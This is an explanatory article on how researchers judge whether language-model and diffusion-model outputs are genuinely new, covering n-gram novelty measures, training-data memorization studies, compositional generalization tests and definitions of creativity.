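# What counts as genuine novelty for AI models trained on web-scale data

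## What it means to call a model's output new

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, following patterns it has learned from an enormous body of earlier writing. Because that body covers so much of what people have written, readers disagree about whether the program ever produces anything new or only recombines quotations. They disagree partly because "new" has several meanings, and a text can be new in one sense but not in another.

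Suppose a user asks a model for a rhymed poem about a tax audit, and the reply begins:

> The auditor came on a Tuesday in rain,
> With a folder of questions, a pen on a chain;
> I offered her coffee, receipts in a shoe,
> And she counted the mileage from Dover to Crewe.

These four lines are new in the sense that almost certainly no earlier document contains them, but they are old in other ways. The galloping four-beat line and paired rhymes are those of "A Visit from St. Nicholas", the Christmas poem of 1823. The nervous taxpayer who keeps receipts in a box (here, a shoe) is a stock figure, and the subject came from the user.

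### What a model learns from

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) reports about 1.1 tokens per word for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, so "on a Tuesday" is a 3-gram of words.

The pretraining corpus is the body of text from which a model first learns. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models along with their corpora, so outsiders can measure and search the text. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, report 2.6 trillion tokens for the first OLMo and 4.2 trillion for OLMo-2. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) reports 5.9 trillion for the newer Olmo 3. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need well over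 ten thousand years to read the smallest of the three.

Such figures are approximate. infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation of a search engine for these corpora, lists 4.6 trillion tokens for OLMo-2. Token counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. One sample of the first OLMo's corpus comes to 9.2 billion tokens with one tokenizer and 8.0 billion with another.

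Pretraining adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it gives a high probability to the token that comes next in the corpus. The model thereby approximates the training distribution, the pattern of probabilities from which the training data are treated as samples. McCoy and colleagues stress that models are meant to learn this distribution and not just memorize the particular texts. After "The auditor came on a", a good model gives "Tuesday" a fair probability and "Crewe" almost none, whether or not any document contains the phrase. A sentence that appears nowhere in the corpus can therefore still be entirely typical of it.

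After pretraining, models go through post-training on instructions, preferences or rewards. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023), in *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*, describe a common recipe: developers tune the model on answers that people wrote, train a second model to predict which answers people rank higher, and then tune the first model to score well with the second. Some developers add a stage between pretraining and post-training, such as the "midtraining" on 100 billion selected tokens described in *Olmo 3* (2025). A search for the origin of a phrase has to cover all of these stages. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo models by matching their output against their training text.

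Outsiders cannot run such a search for most of the leading models, because the developers do not publish the data. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), by one of infini-gram's builders, treats the open corpora as "some proxy" for the closed ones. Saakyan and colleagues included GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 in their study, but they call their novelty estimates for those two models imprecise because the training data is not public.

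### An experiment in which newness was certain

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by writing the training data themselves, as Lake and Baroni (2017) did in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They tested whether neural networks can correctly handle new combinations of familiar parts, an ability called compositional generalization. For example, a person who learns the made-up verb "to dax" immediately understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax".

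Lake and Baroni wrote a small grammar, SCAN, with a vocabulary of 13 words. It generates 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "turn left twice" becomes LTURN LTURN. They trained recurrent networks, then the dominant design for this kind of task, on some of the commands and tested them on others. Because they had the complete list and chose which commands to use for training, they could be certain that the held-out commands were new to the network.

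Held-out commands could still differ greatly in how new they were. When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80 percent of the commands, the best network got 99.8 percent of the remainder right. Those test commands were new combinations of familiar parts. For example, "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" was not in the training set, but each half of it occurred there 83 times. In a harder test, the training set contained "jump" only on its own, along with every combination of the other verbs. The best network then got 1.2 percent of commands such as "jump twice" right. Adding 8 different composed "jump" commands to the training set raised accuracy on the rest to 38.3 percent, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4 percent.

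Lake and Baroni repeated the hard test with "turn left" in place of "jump", and the best network scored 90.3 percent. "Turn left" was just as isolated in the training commands as "jump" had been, but its action, LTURN, also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had plenty of evidence about how to use it. Someone judging newness by searching the training commands for "turn left" would miss this evidence, even in a corpus this small.

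The scores come from small networks of their time. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) describes these tasks as already solved by several specialized methods, though still hard for conventional networks. Holding out a command guarantees that it is new to the network, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the network composes meanings as a person would. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reports good accuracy on a new verb from simple models that predict each action without access to the actions they have already produced.

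When a model is trained on a large part of the web, researchers can't even guarantee that a test question is new to it. Nobody can list everything people have put online, as Lake and Baroni could list their commands, and nobody sorted it with later tests in mind. Test questions end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. *Infini-gram mini*, a project that indexed 46 terabytes of internet text, found contamination of up to 40 percent in SQuAD, a standard set of reading-comprehension questions. The developers of Olmo 3 built a new decontamination method to keep test items out of their midtraining data. Even when the corpus is open, a search that finds no exact match does not rule out a paraphrase, a translation, or the same poem with a dentist in place of the auditor.

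### Three choices behind a claim of novelty

Anyone who calls an output new has decided, usually without saying so, what to compare, what to compare it with, and how different the two must be.

The unit of comparison may be a string of words, a sentence structure, a plot, an idea, a method or a result. In the tax-audit stanza, the phrase "on a Tuesday" is old, as are the verse form and the comic situation, but the stanza as a whole is new. More generally, McCoy and colleagues found that the two-word sequences models produce are rarely new, while sequences of more than six words almost always are. A text has surface novelty if its string of words does not occur in the reference set, and structural novelty if its organization or idea is still new after the text is paraphrased and its names are replaced. The stanza clearly has surface novelty, but its claim to structural novelty is weak, since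 little remains after someone retells it in prose with a different official.

In SCAN, whether a test command counts as new depends on whether we compare strings or rules. Lake and Baroni point out that training and test commands would look quite similar to a learner that had extracted the rules. The string "jump twice" is new, but many training examples illustrate the rule behind it, "do the action, then do it again."

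The reference set, which the unit is compared with, may be a corpus, the public record, one person's experience, or a set of other outputs. McCoy and colleagues count a phrase as a duplicate if it occurs in the training set or in the prompt and the text generated so far, which is sensible because a model can also copy from its user. In the stanza, the pairing of light verse with a tax audit is old relative to the prompt. Franceschelli and Musolesi make the same observation about poems on mathematical theories. Mathematics in verse may surprise an outside reader, but the idea was the user's. They also distinguish what is new to the producer, new in history, and new to the beholder. The stanza might seem new to a user who has never read a comic poem about taxes, but familiar to an accountant who collects them.

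A model's other outputs are also a reference set, though a single user never sees them all. If a thousand people send the same request and two hundred of them get a poem in which an auditor arrives in the rain, each poem may be absent from the corpus and still be a near copy of the others. McCoy and colleagues call variety among outputs diversity and distinguish it from novelty, since a model could produce the same new sentence repeatedly.

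The remaining question is how different an output must be to count as new. Replacing "Crewe" with "Looe" makes the stanza, strictly, a new string, but hardly anyone would call it a new poem. No natural cut-off exists, so researchers have to set one. McCoy and colleagues use human writing as the baseline. They measure how much human text from the same source as the training data repeats that data, and conclude that a model is not copying excessively if its text is at least as new. This allows for ordinary repetition, such as the title of a book, but it makes the result depend on whose writing serves as the baseline. The stanza's borrowed meter would look unremarkable beside other comic verse about taxes, because human writers of light verse borrow meters all the time, but it would look derivative beside the work of poets known for inventing forms.

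### Why newness alone is cheap

People who ask whether a model's poem is new often want to know whether it is creative, which takes more than novelty. Under the definition usually cited, from the psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger's 2012 article "The Standard Definition of Creativity", creative work must be both original and effective. Other writers call the second condition value, usefulness or appropriateness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023) gives the common reason for including this condition, which is that a meaningless string of letters can be new but worthless. Kant is often credited with the same thought because he wrote that "there can be original nonsense".

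Random nonsense easily passes a test of newness. Ten tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷ different sequences, while a corpus of 4.2 trillion tokens contains at most 4.2 trillion different ten-token sequences. The chance that a random sequence is already in the corpus is therefore below one in 10³⁴. Even with three tokens, at least 96% of random sequences would be new. Language models have settings that make their output more random by picking less probable tokens more often. McCoy and colleagues tried a range of these settings and found that every change that raised novelty lowered the quality of the text, by their rough automatic measure.

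Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, turn the two conditions into a formula. If one simply adds a score for originality to a score for usefulness, an airplane made of cinderblocks does well on originality alone, and a reinvented wheel does well on usefulness alone. They multiply instead:

C = Uᵅ × Oᵝ, with α + β = 1

Here U is usefulness and O is originality, each between 0 and 1, and the exponents set their relative weight. If U or O is zero, the score is zero. The weights are a matter of judgment, and Kim and Runco expect them to differ between fields and cultures.

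Saakyan and colleagues tested how much newness and creativity differ in prose. They had 26 professional writers read short passages of fiction, some by people and some by models, and judge individual expressions. An expression counted as creative if it made sense by itself, fit its context and struck the reader as novel. Among the quarter of expressions with the rarest wording relative to the training corpus, about 91 percent of judgments were that the expression was not creative. For example, "stitched the frayed edges of cloaks and ragged seams of fear" was new to the corpus but made little sense. A rater found "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" creative in its context, although its wording is common. The 91 percent figure should be read with care, because the writers judged only 7 percent of expressions novel. The odds of a creative judgment roughly doubled with each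 standard deviation of rarity, but rare wording is still too weak a clue to define creativity.

Some philosophers reject the value condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison Hills and Alexander Bird hold that an elaborate torture device may be creative even if it fails at its purpose. But they still require more than newness, because they think a creative thing must also have come about in the right way.

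Runco has also moved toward conditions on the process, because of AI. The standard definition can serve as a test of products or as a description of what a creative process achieves, and these two readings can now give different answers because models produce poems and ideas that seem original and effective. In a review of *The Hard Problems of AI*, Runco (2025) concludes that the definition is too liberal if a machine can meet it, and adds authenticity and intentionality. Under those conditions, the tax-audit poem could be funny and new relative to every reference set and still not qualify.

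## New wording: comparing text with the training corpus

The most direct way to check whether an output is new is to search for its words in the model's training text. This requires an open corpus, and it doesn't measure how the output was produced or whether it is any good. Within those limits it gives exact answers, and most attempts to measure machine novelty start from it.

### Counting new n-grams

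Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, call the basic quantity n-novelty. It is the share of a text's n-grams that do not occur in the corpus. Suppose the entire corpus consists of three documents of one sentence each:

> The auditor came on a Monday.
>
> We met on a Tuesday in March.
>
> She left with a red pen and a folder.

A model then writes ten words: "The auditor came on a Tuesday with a red folder." If we ignore capitals and punctuation, every single word is old. Of the nine 2-grams, "Tuesday with" and "red folder" are new, which makes the 2-novelty 2/9, or 22 percent. Longer n-grams give higher figures:

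| n | n-grams in the sentence | New ones | n-novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 100% |

The same sentence is 22 percent new or entirely new depending on n, so a novelty figure means little without its n. The figure never falls as n grows, because if an n-gram appears in the training corpus, so does every shorter sequence within it.

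To avoid settling on one n, Merrill and colleagues also record the non-novel suffix length at each word, which is the length of the longest run of words ending there that occurs in the corpus. At the first "a" it is 5, since "The auditor came on a" occurs in the corpus. At "Tuesday" it drops to 3, for "on a Tuesday", and at "with" to 1. The ten values are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 3, 1, 2, 3 and 1, with a mean of 2.5 and a maximum of 5. In a long text the maximum is worth reporting separately, because one copied page can have little effect on the mean.

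Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, turn the same kind of lookup into a probability. To predict a word, they take the longest run of words just before it that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and count how often the corpus continues that run with the word in question:

P∞(word | preceding words) = count(longest matching run + word) / count(longest matching run)

This is the infinity-gram probability. In the toy corpus, the longest matching run before "Tuesday" is "The auditor came on a". It occurs once and is followed by "Monday", so "Tuesday" gets a probability of zero. Looking back only two words, to "on a", would give it one half. An expression's perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities, and it is high when the wording is unexpected given the corpus. A single zero makes the perplexity infinite, so Liu and colleagues do not compute it for the infinity-gram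 alone, and anyone using it as a novelty score needs a rule for zeros.

To avoid reading trillions of tokens for every query, Liu and colleagues sort all positions in the corpus by the text that follows them. This puts all occurrences of a phrase side by side, so a program can count them by finding the first and last with binary search. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Merrill and colleagues built a different index, Rusty-DAWG, adapted from tools for searching genomes. Its search time does not grow with the corpus, but it needs about four times as much storage.

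### The first measurements

McCoy and colleagues introduced a set of such analyses called RAVEN. They tested three models trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and GPT-2, which was trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. They had each model continue 1,000 passages of human writing and compared the continuations with what the human writers had written next.

The models' short word sequences were less often new than people's. In the Wikipedia setting, 6 percent of the human writers' two-word sequences were new, against 2 to 3 percent of the models'. For three-word sequences, the figures were 31 percent and 17 to 22 percent. For sequences longer than six words, the models' were more often new. However, several GPT-2 outputs of more than 1,000 words appear whole in its training data. Models seem especially prone to copying text that occurs many times in the corpus. The Wikipedia corpus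 has 159 formulaic articles on editions of The Boat Race, a rowing competition, and all three Wikipedia models reproduced a 100-word sequence that occurs 56 times in the corpus.

McCoy and colleagues also compared sentence structure. They used parsers, programs that analyze grammar, to reduce each sentence to a tree of phrases with the words removed. "The auditor opened a folder" and "A dentist closed the door" have the same tree. For Transformer-XL, one of the Wikipedia models, 74 percent of sentences had a tree that appeared nowhere in the training data, close to the human figure of 76 percent. For GPT-2 the figure was 64 percent, against 61 percent for people writing on the web. The researchers also checked single grammatical links between two words, such as "auditor" as the subject of "opened". The models mostly reused links from their training data. Only 7 percent of Transformer-XL's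 links were new, compared with 13 percent of the human writers'.

Parsers make mistakes, especially on unusual sentences, so McCoy and colleagues checked the supposedly new cases by hand and gave figures for only four of their seven grammatical measures. They also examined words GPT-2 had coined, such as "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness". About 96 percent were well formed, compared with 99 percent of the new words in human text. GPT-2 made more mistakes with their meanings. In one passage, a tank with a capacity of 4 milliliters held 10.4 milliliters. Still, a program that only stored and replayed sentences could not have produced these new words or sentence structures.

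### How repetitive the web is

People can't reliably guess what a large corpus contains. Linguists who study children have often assumed that a child who says "teached" must have made the word up, because adults don't say it. McCoy and colleagues searched GPT-2's training data for such regularized forms of all 92 basic irregular English verbs and found every one.

Longer runs also recur more often than one might expect. Merrill and colleagues studied the Pile, a 334-billion-token corpus of web pages, books, code and email whose compilers had set aside some documents for testing. A quarter of these held-out documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training portion, 13.6 percent shared a run of 100, and 2.4 percent had their entire 1,000 tokens in it. Merrill and colleagues attribute the overlap to contamination, because two people writing independently almost never produce the same 50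 tokens and the web is full of reposts and boilerplate.

Even without such duplicates, human writing shares many short sequences with the corpus. Liu and colleagues removed from the Pile any document that overlapped heavily with their test texts. For at least half the tokens in the human-written test text, the six preceding tokens still appeared together, in the same order, somewhere in the remaining corpus. Predicting that the text would continue as the corpus did was correct for 47 percent of tokens.

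Merrill and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile and range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The largest model's output had a larger share of new n-grams than the held-out documents at every n, but much of the text in those documents was already in the corpus. So they also compared the model's output with Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete. Against this second baseline, the model's share was higher only for short runs: 8 percent of its 2-grams were new, compared with 5 percent for the human text. For 10-grams, the figures were 93 percent for the model and 98 percent for the human text, and for 100-grams they were 99 and 100 percent.

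These results are the opposite of McCoy and colleagues' findings for both short and long runs of words. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger models and corpora may be responsible. For long runs, though, the choice of baseline could explain much of the difference. McCoy and colleagues compared their models with held-out text from the same source as the training data, and by that comparison Pythia's long runs also appear to be new more often than people's.

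The long passages that Pythia copied were often text that people copy too. One 64-token passage, from the standard notice of the Apache software license, occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Another, a list of Linux sound libraries, occurs 213,000 times. Pythia also copied more when the researchers made it favor probable tokens. When they halved the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, the share of new 10-grams fell from 93 to 71 percent.

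The training data of commercial chat models is secret, so Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) used 10 terabytes of public web text in its place in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They gave the models everyday requests and measured what share of each answer consisted of strings of at least 50 characters, roughly eight to ten words, that also appear in the web text. The average ranged from about 7 percent for Google's Gemini models to over 15 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The true overlap with the training data may be higher, because the web text lacks private and recent data.

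The overlap varied widely with the type of request. It averaged over 27 percent in encyclopedia entries, while half of the short stories written for prompts from a Reddit forum contained no such string. The median human text contained none in any of the three kinds of writing compared, but human movie reviews averaged over 7 percent because some reviewers had plagiarized. To test whether common phrasing explained the overlap, Aerni and colleagues asked the models for news articles about events before and after each model's training data ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Common news phrasing would have affected both groups, so memory of particular texts must account for much of the difference.

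### The Creativity Index

n-novelty counts n-grams, which makes it a little awkward to interpret, since one unusual word can turn many overlapping n-grams new at once. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, count words instead. They define L-uniqueness as the share of a text's words that do not lie inside any run of L or more words found in a reference corpus. In the toy example, the only old run of at least four words is "The auditor came on a". It covers five of the ten words, so L-uniqueness at L = 4 is 50 percent. At L = 3, "on a Tuesday" and "with a red" count as well, leaving only "folder" uncovered, and the figure drops to 10 percent. At L = 6 it is 100 percent.

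The Creativity Index is the sum of L-uniqueness over a range of L. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a study of prompts for creative writing, uses a version of it that averages L-uniqueness over L from 5 to 12. The toy sentence scores 0.5 at L = 5 and 1 at the seven other lengths, so its average is 0.94 out of 1, which is high for a sentence assembled from pieces of three others. Because the minimum length is five words, a text assembled entirely from four-word snippets would score 1.

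Lu and colleagues compared published novels, popular poems and famous speeches with passages that models wrote from the same opening sentences. The models included ChatGPT and the largest chat versions of LLaMA 2 and OLMo, and the reference corpus held 900 million web documents. For human texts older than the corpus, they first removed any document that copied, quoted or cited the text, because copies of a famous work, such as one by Hemingway, would otherwise reduce its score to zero. The index averaged 66.2 percent higher for the human texts than for the models' passages. The gap was 31.1 percent for poems, 52.2 percent for novels and 115.3 percent for speeches. The human writers were mostly professionals.

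When Lu and colleagues also counted close paraphrases of short runs of words as matches, the gap for novels grew to 102.5 percent. The models' matches were also concentrated in fewer documents. On average, it took about 13 documents to cover half the words of a machine-written text, compared with about 41 for a human-written one.

The index can also overstate the novelty of models whose training data lies outside the reference corpus, because phrases they learned elsewhere look new. For GPT-4, Lu and colleagues therefore built a reference corpus from the output of three other models. The human index was then 30.3 percent higher than GPT-4's. That result shows how much GPT-4 sounds like other models, but little about whether its sentences were in its training data.

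A high index can come from original word choices or simply from a style unlike the web's. Classic literature scored 21.6 percent higher than young adult fiction, but Lu and colleagues point out that older English is harder to rebuild from modern web pages. A dull letter from 1850 might score high for the same reason.

### Adding quality to the score

Because nonsense does well on newness alone, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, combine originality, the share of n-grams absent from the model's training data, with a quality score for the task. They take the harmonic mean of the two:

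novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

Suppose one poem has an originality of 0.8 and a quality of 0.3, and another has 0.5 and 0.6. The ordinary average is 0.55 for both. The harmonic mean is 0.48/1.1, or 0.44, for the first and 0.60/1.1, or 0.55, for the second, so the second poem scores higher. As with Kim and Runco's product, a zero on either measure makes the whole score zero, and a very high value on one cannot make up for a low value on the other.

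They applied the measure to three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry to instructions, and solving a practical problem with everyday objects. An earlier version, *Beyond Memorization* (2025), describes the set-up in detail. They measured originality as the share of 4-, 5- or 6-grams that were new, choosing those lengths because almost all shorter n-grams already appear in the training data and almost all longer ones don't. GPT-4o rated quality from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled its ratings to between 0 and 1. The combined score therefore depends on ratings that correlate only moderately with people's, at between 0.53 and 0.62.

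Raising the temperature made the text steadily more original, but the combined score rose and then fell as quality collapsed. Asking a model for rare and high-quality text had a small effect. It helped a little with stories and poems, where originality rose more than quality fell, but hurt the practical solutions.

### Are larger models more or less novel?

Merrill and colleagues found that larger models write less novel text. The mean non-novel suffix length rose from 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model to 6.2 for the largest. Liu and colleagues saw a slight shift in the same direction in other models. But *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, in the version accepted for ICLR 2026, reports that novelty reliably increases with size across OLMo models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

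A larger model can be less novel than a smaller one by one measure and more novel by another, even when both measures are applied to the same texts. Suppose 50% of a small model's 5-grams are new and its quality score is 0.4, while 45% of a larger model's 5-grams are new and its quality score is 0.6. The larger model is less novel by n-gram matching but more novel by the harmonic mean of the two figures, which is 0.51 for the larger model and 0.44 for the smaller. Two researchers who reported these opposite results would still agree about what each model wrote and how many of its n-grams were in the corpus.

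The OLMo figures in the earlier version follow this pattern closely. In the story task, the share of new 5-grams barely changed, from 37.6 percent for the model with 1 billion parameters to 37.4 percent for the one with 7 billion. Quality rose from 0.61 to 0.77, which raised the harmonic mean of the two averages from 0.47 to 0.50. In the later version, Padmakumar and colleagues again attribute the effect of size to quality.

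A smaller discrepancy remains in the n-gram counts. Merrill and colleagues found that the mean suffix length rose from 5.3 for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to 6.2 for the one with 12 billion, which points to more copying. For the same two models, Padmakumar and colleagues found slightly more new 5-grams in the larger one's stories (53.2 percent against 51.2) and poetry (57.3 against 53.3). However, the two studies analyzed different kinds of text. Merrill and colleagues let the models write without a prompt, which sometimes produced license notices and code, and a model asked for a line of verse is less likely to produce these. A few very long copied runs can also raise a mean, and the longest was 376 tokens for the larger model and 198 for the smaller. In other studies, neither McCoy and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues found a clear effect of model size on the novelty of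 wording.

Two studies disagree on whether post-training makes a model's wording more or less novel. Lu and colleagues found that training on human preferences lowered the Creativity Index by an average of 30.1 percent across three model families, although the drop was only 8.9 percent when close paraphrases also counted as matches. They speculate that the models had learned a style people like. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar and colleagues found that the post-trained OLMo used more new n-grams than the original, especially in poetry, where the share of new 5-grams rose from 41 to 71 percent. They suspect the results differ because they searched the model's own training data, while Lu and colleagues searched a general web corpus. But they compared only one pair of models, and the texts in the two studies also differed, ranging from one line of verse to several paragraphs of a novel.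 Nobody seems to have run both measures on the same outputs, which would show how much the reference set matters.

### What professional writers thought was new

Padmakumar and colleagues used a model to judge quality because human judgment is slow and expensive. Saakyan and colleagues hired 26 professional writers instead. The researchers took 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in *The New Yorker* and had two OLMo models write 50 more from summaries of the human ones. Three of the writers read each passage and judged the sense, fit and novelty of about half of its expressions. Including a small follow-up, the study collected 8,618 such annotations of 2,783 expressions.

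Saakyan and colleagues measured how rare the wording was by its perplexity under the infinity-gram. In the rarest quarter of expressions, 91 percent of judgments were that the expression was not creative. That figure could partly reflect disagreement among the three readers, but about 79 percent of the distinct expressions in that quarter struck no reader as creative.

The measure also missed much of what the writers admired. About a quarter of the expressions someone judged creative had below-average perplexity, and 8 percent were in the lowest quarter. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a human story. The wording is ordinary, but a reader praised it for conveying the narrator's emotional distance. A search of the corpus can't detect that effect, because it depends on who says the line and when.

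In the models' passages, rare wording was also less likely than common wording to fit its context, which was not true of the human passages. Each standard deviation of rarity lowered the odds of a good fit by about 16 percent for the older OLMo and 38 percent for the newer one. A likely reason is that people usually depart from common phrasing on purpose, while a model may do so because it happened to sample a less probable token.

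The follow-up covered five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The odds that a reader judged an expression creative were about half those for human writing, roughly the same as for the OLMo models. GPT-5 wrote of someone who "said the morning blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". This was highly novel by the n-gram measure, but a writer marked it as not fitting its context. With only ten passages, the plausible range for each model is wide, from less than a third of the human odds to nearly equal. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and these results may not hold for them.

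Saakyan and colleagues then asked GPT-5 to pick out novel expressions in pairs of passages, one by a trained writer and one by a model, both imitating a famous author. Experts were more likely to prefer a passage if GPT-5 found more novel expressions in it, relative to its length. The Creativity Index also predicted the experts' preferences, but it added nothing detectable once the analysis included GPT-5's counts. GPT-5's advantage over the index was small. GPT-5 was much worse at finding expressions that didn't fit their context than at finding novel ones, and poor fit is the most common fault in models' new phrases.

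### What a match proves

A long match is strong evidence of copying, though a match of only five tokens may just be a common English phrase. Merrill and colleagues estimate that in text with no copying, nearly all runs of 23 or more tokens should be new, assuming most tokens are at least somewhat unpredictable. A shared run of 50 tokens is therefore very unlikely to be an accident.

Even a long match does not identify the source. When a model writes out the Apache license, no search can determine which of the 45,000 copies it learned from. A match with a published text also does not prove that the text was in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) counts a text as part of the training data if the two share even one run of a chosen length. It finds that models can still complete texts that share no such run.

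A search that finds no match rules out verbatim copying of runs of text above the chosen length from the documents searched. This result is firm for an OLMo model but much weaker for a closed model, since the source may be in data that outsiders cannot search.

Light editing can hide copying from the search even when the corpus is complete. If a model copies a 100-word passage from a training document but replaces every tenth word, every run of ten words contains a replacement. The passage's 10-novelty is therefore 100 percent, although 90 of its words are copied in their original order. Shorter runs reveal more of the copying. About half of the passage's 5-grams still match the original, and its L-uniqueness at L = 5 is only 10 percent. A thorough paraphrase would escape these measures too, which is why *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* searches the corpus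 for passages with a similar meaning instead of the same words.

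## New structure: when the wording is new and the idea is not

Paraphrasing a text, translating it, and renaming its characters, variables or components helps show whether its idea is new. Any novelty that remains after these changes is structural, and the rest was surface novelty.

*West Side Story* moves *Romeo and Juliet* to New York and replaces the feuding families with street gangs. It keeps almost none of Shakespeare's lines, but swapping the names and places back shows that most of the plot is his: the meeting at a dance, the secret love, the killing in a fight, the message that goes wrong. Maria, unlike Juliet, is still alive at the end. The test is therefore more useful for listing the remaining differences than for judging the whole work.

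A proof with renamed variables has no new structure at all. Euclid showed that no finite list contains all prime numbers by multiplying the primes on the list together and adding 1, which gives a number with a prime factor that is not on the list. Writing *q* for *p* and *M* for *N* changes nearly every formula but none of the steps, so a search for matching strings could classify much of the proof as new.

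A new argument can also be made in familiar words. In 1891, Georg Cantor published a new way to show that some infinite collections cannot be listed. Given any list of endless sequences of 0s and 1s, one can build another sequence that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. The new sequence therefore cannot be on the list. Cantor used the letters *m* and *w* where modern textbooks use digits, but the argument is the same, and it stays the same in any language.

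The test is stricter than comparing grammar. Most of the sentence trees that McCoy and colleagues found in GPT-2's output were new, but rephrasing a sentence changes its tree, so a new tree isn't evidence of a new idea. The test also discards much that readers value. Puns rarely survive translation, and a limerick retold in prose is no longer a limerick. The test therefore suits plots, arguments and methods better than verse.

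### New parts, new combinations and new rules

An input that is still new after being paraphrased may have a new part, a new combination of known parts, or a new rule for combining them. In Lake and Baroni's command language, a made-up verb such as "dax" is a new part, and "jump twice" is a new combination for a network that has seen "jump" and "walk twice". A language in which "twice" came first and meant "do the action backwards" would have a new rule.

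The philosopher Margaret Boden drew the best-known distinction of this sort, between combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) names the three forms, and her earlier article *Creativity and artificial intelligence* defines them. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an improbable way, as many poetic images and analogies do. A good analogy takes some judgment, because the two ideas must share a structure. Exploratory creativity works within an existing style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Its results, such as a new fugue, can be unexpected, but anyone who knows the style can see that they obey its rules. Transformational creativity changes one or more of the rules to allow structures that could not have arisen before, as when Arnold Schoenberg gave up the home key.

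The line between exploring a style and transforming it is not sharp. The National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010) describes a range from slightly changing the limits of a style to changing them so much that people can think of things they could not have thought of before.

That condition is hard to apply to a language model, which gives at least a tiny probability to every possible sequence of tokens. Strictly speaking, the model could have written any text before, so "could not" has to mean something weaker, such as "would almost never have". Boden holds that AI can model all three forms, and regards whether a computer could "really" be creative as a philosophical question without a clear answer.

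### Images made from patches

Researchers can rarely trace how a model assembled an output from its parts, but small image generators are an exception. These are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise that has been added to images. They generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with a puzzle. A model that learned this task perfectly would only ever return its training images. At each step, it would estimate how likely it is that the current noisy image *x* began as each training image *xᵢ*, and move toward the likely ones. Leaving out scaling factors, the movement is

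Σᵢ Wᵢ × (xᵢ − x)

where *Wᵢ* is the probability for training image *i*. Moving closer to one image raises its probability, which strengthens its pull, until the process ends in an exact copy. Any originality must therefore come from failing to learn the task perfectly.

Kamb and Ganguli identified two limits that make convolutional networks, a common design for image models, fail in a useful way. Each pixel responds only to a small window around it, and the network treats every window alike, except where the image's edges give clues to position. They worked out the best possible denoiser under these limits. The formula keeps its form, but it now compares the window around each pixel with patches from anywhere in any training image. Distant parts of a picture can therefore come from different sources. The result is a mosaic in which each pixel is copied from the center of the training patch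 that best matches its surroundings.

Their smallest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and windows of 3 × 3 pixels. In a finished picture, each pixel must have the majority color of its own window. Vertical stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, because at least six of the nine pixels in every window share the center's color. A picture 32 pixels wide, with its left and right edges joined, has room for 16 such stripes, and each can be black or white, which gives 2¹⁶ pictures. Excluding the two training images leaves 65,534 new ones, counting only these striped patterns.

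The theory also predicts individual pictures. When Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and trained networks the same starting noise, the formula typically accounted for about 90 percent or more of the variation in the network's picture. It reproduced known mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages of removing noise, each pixel responds to a window less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can become a leg regardless of how many legs there already are. The match was weaker, about 77 percent, for a model with attention, which lets distant parts of the picture influence each other.

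Whether a model makes realistic new images depends on more than small windows. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The standard version made fairly realistic new faces. A version with larger windows mostly copied the training photographs, and one with smaller windows distorted the faces. A version with the standard window but less internal capacity produced blurry faces. Levine and Weiss conclude that a model succeeds only if its design happens to suit the kind of data.

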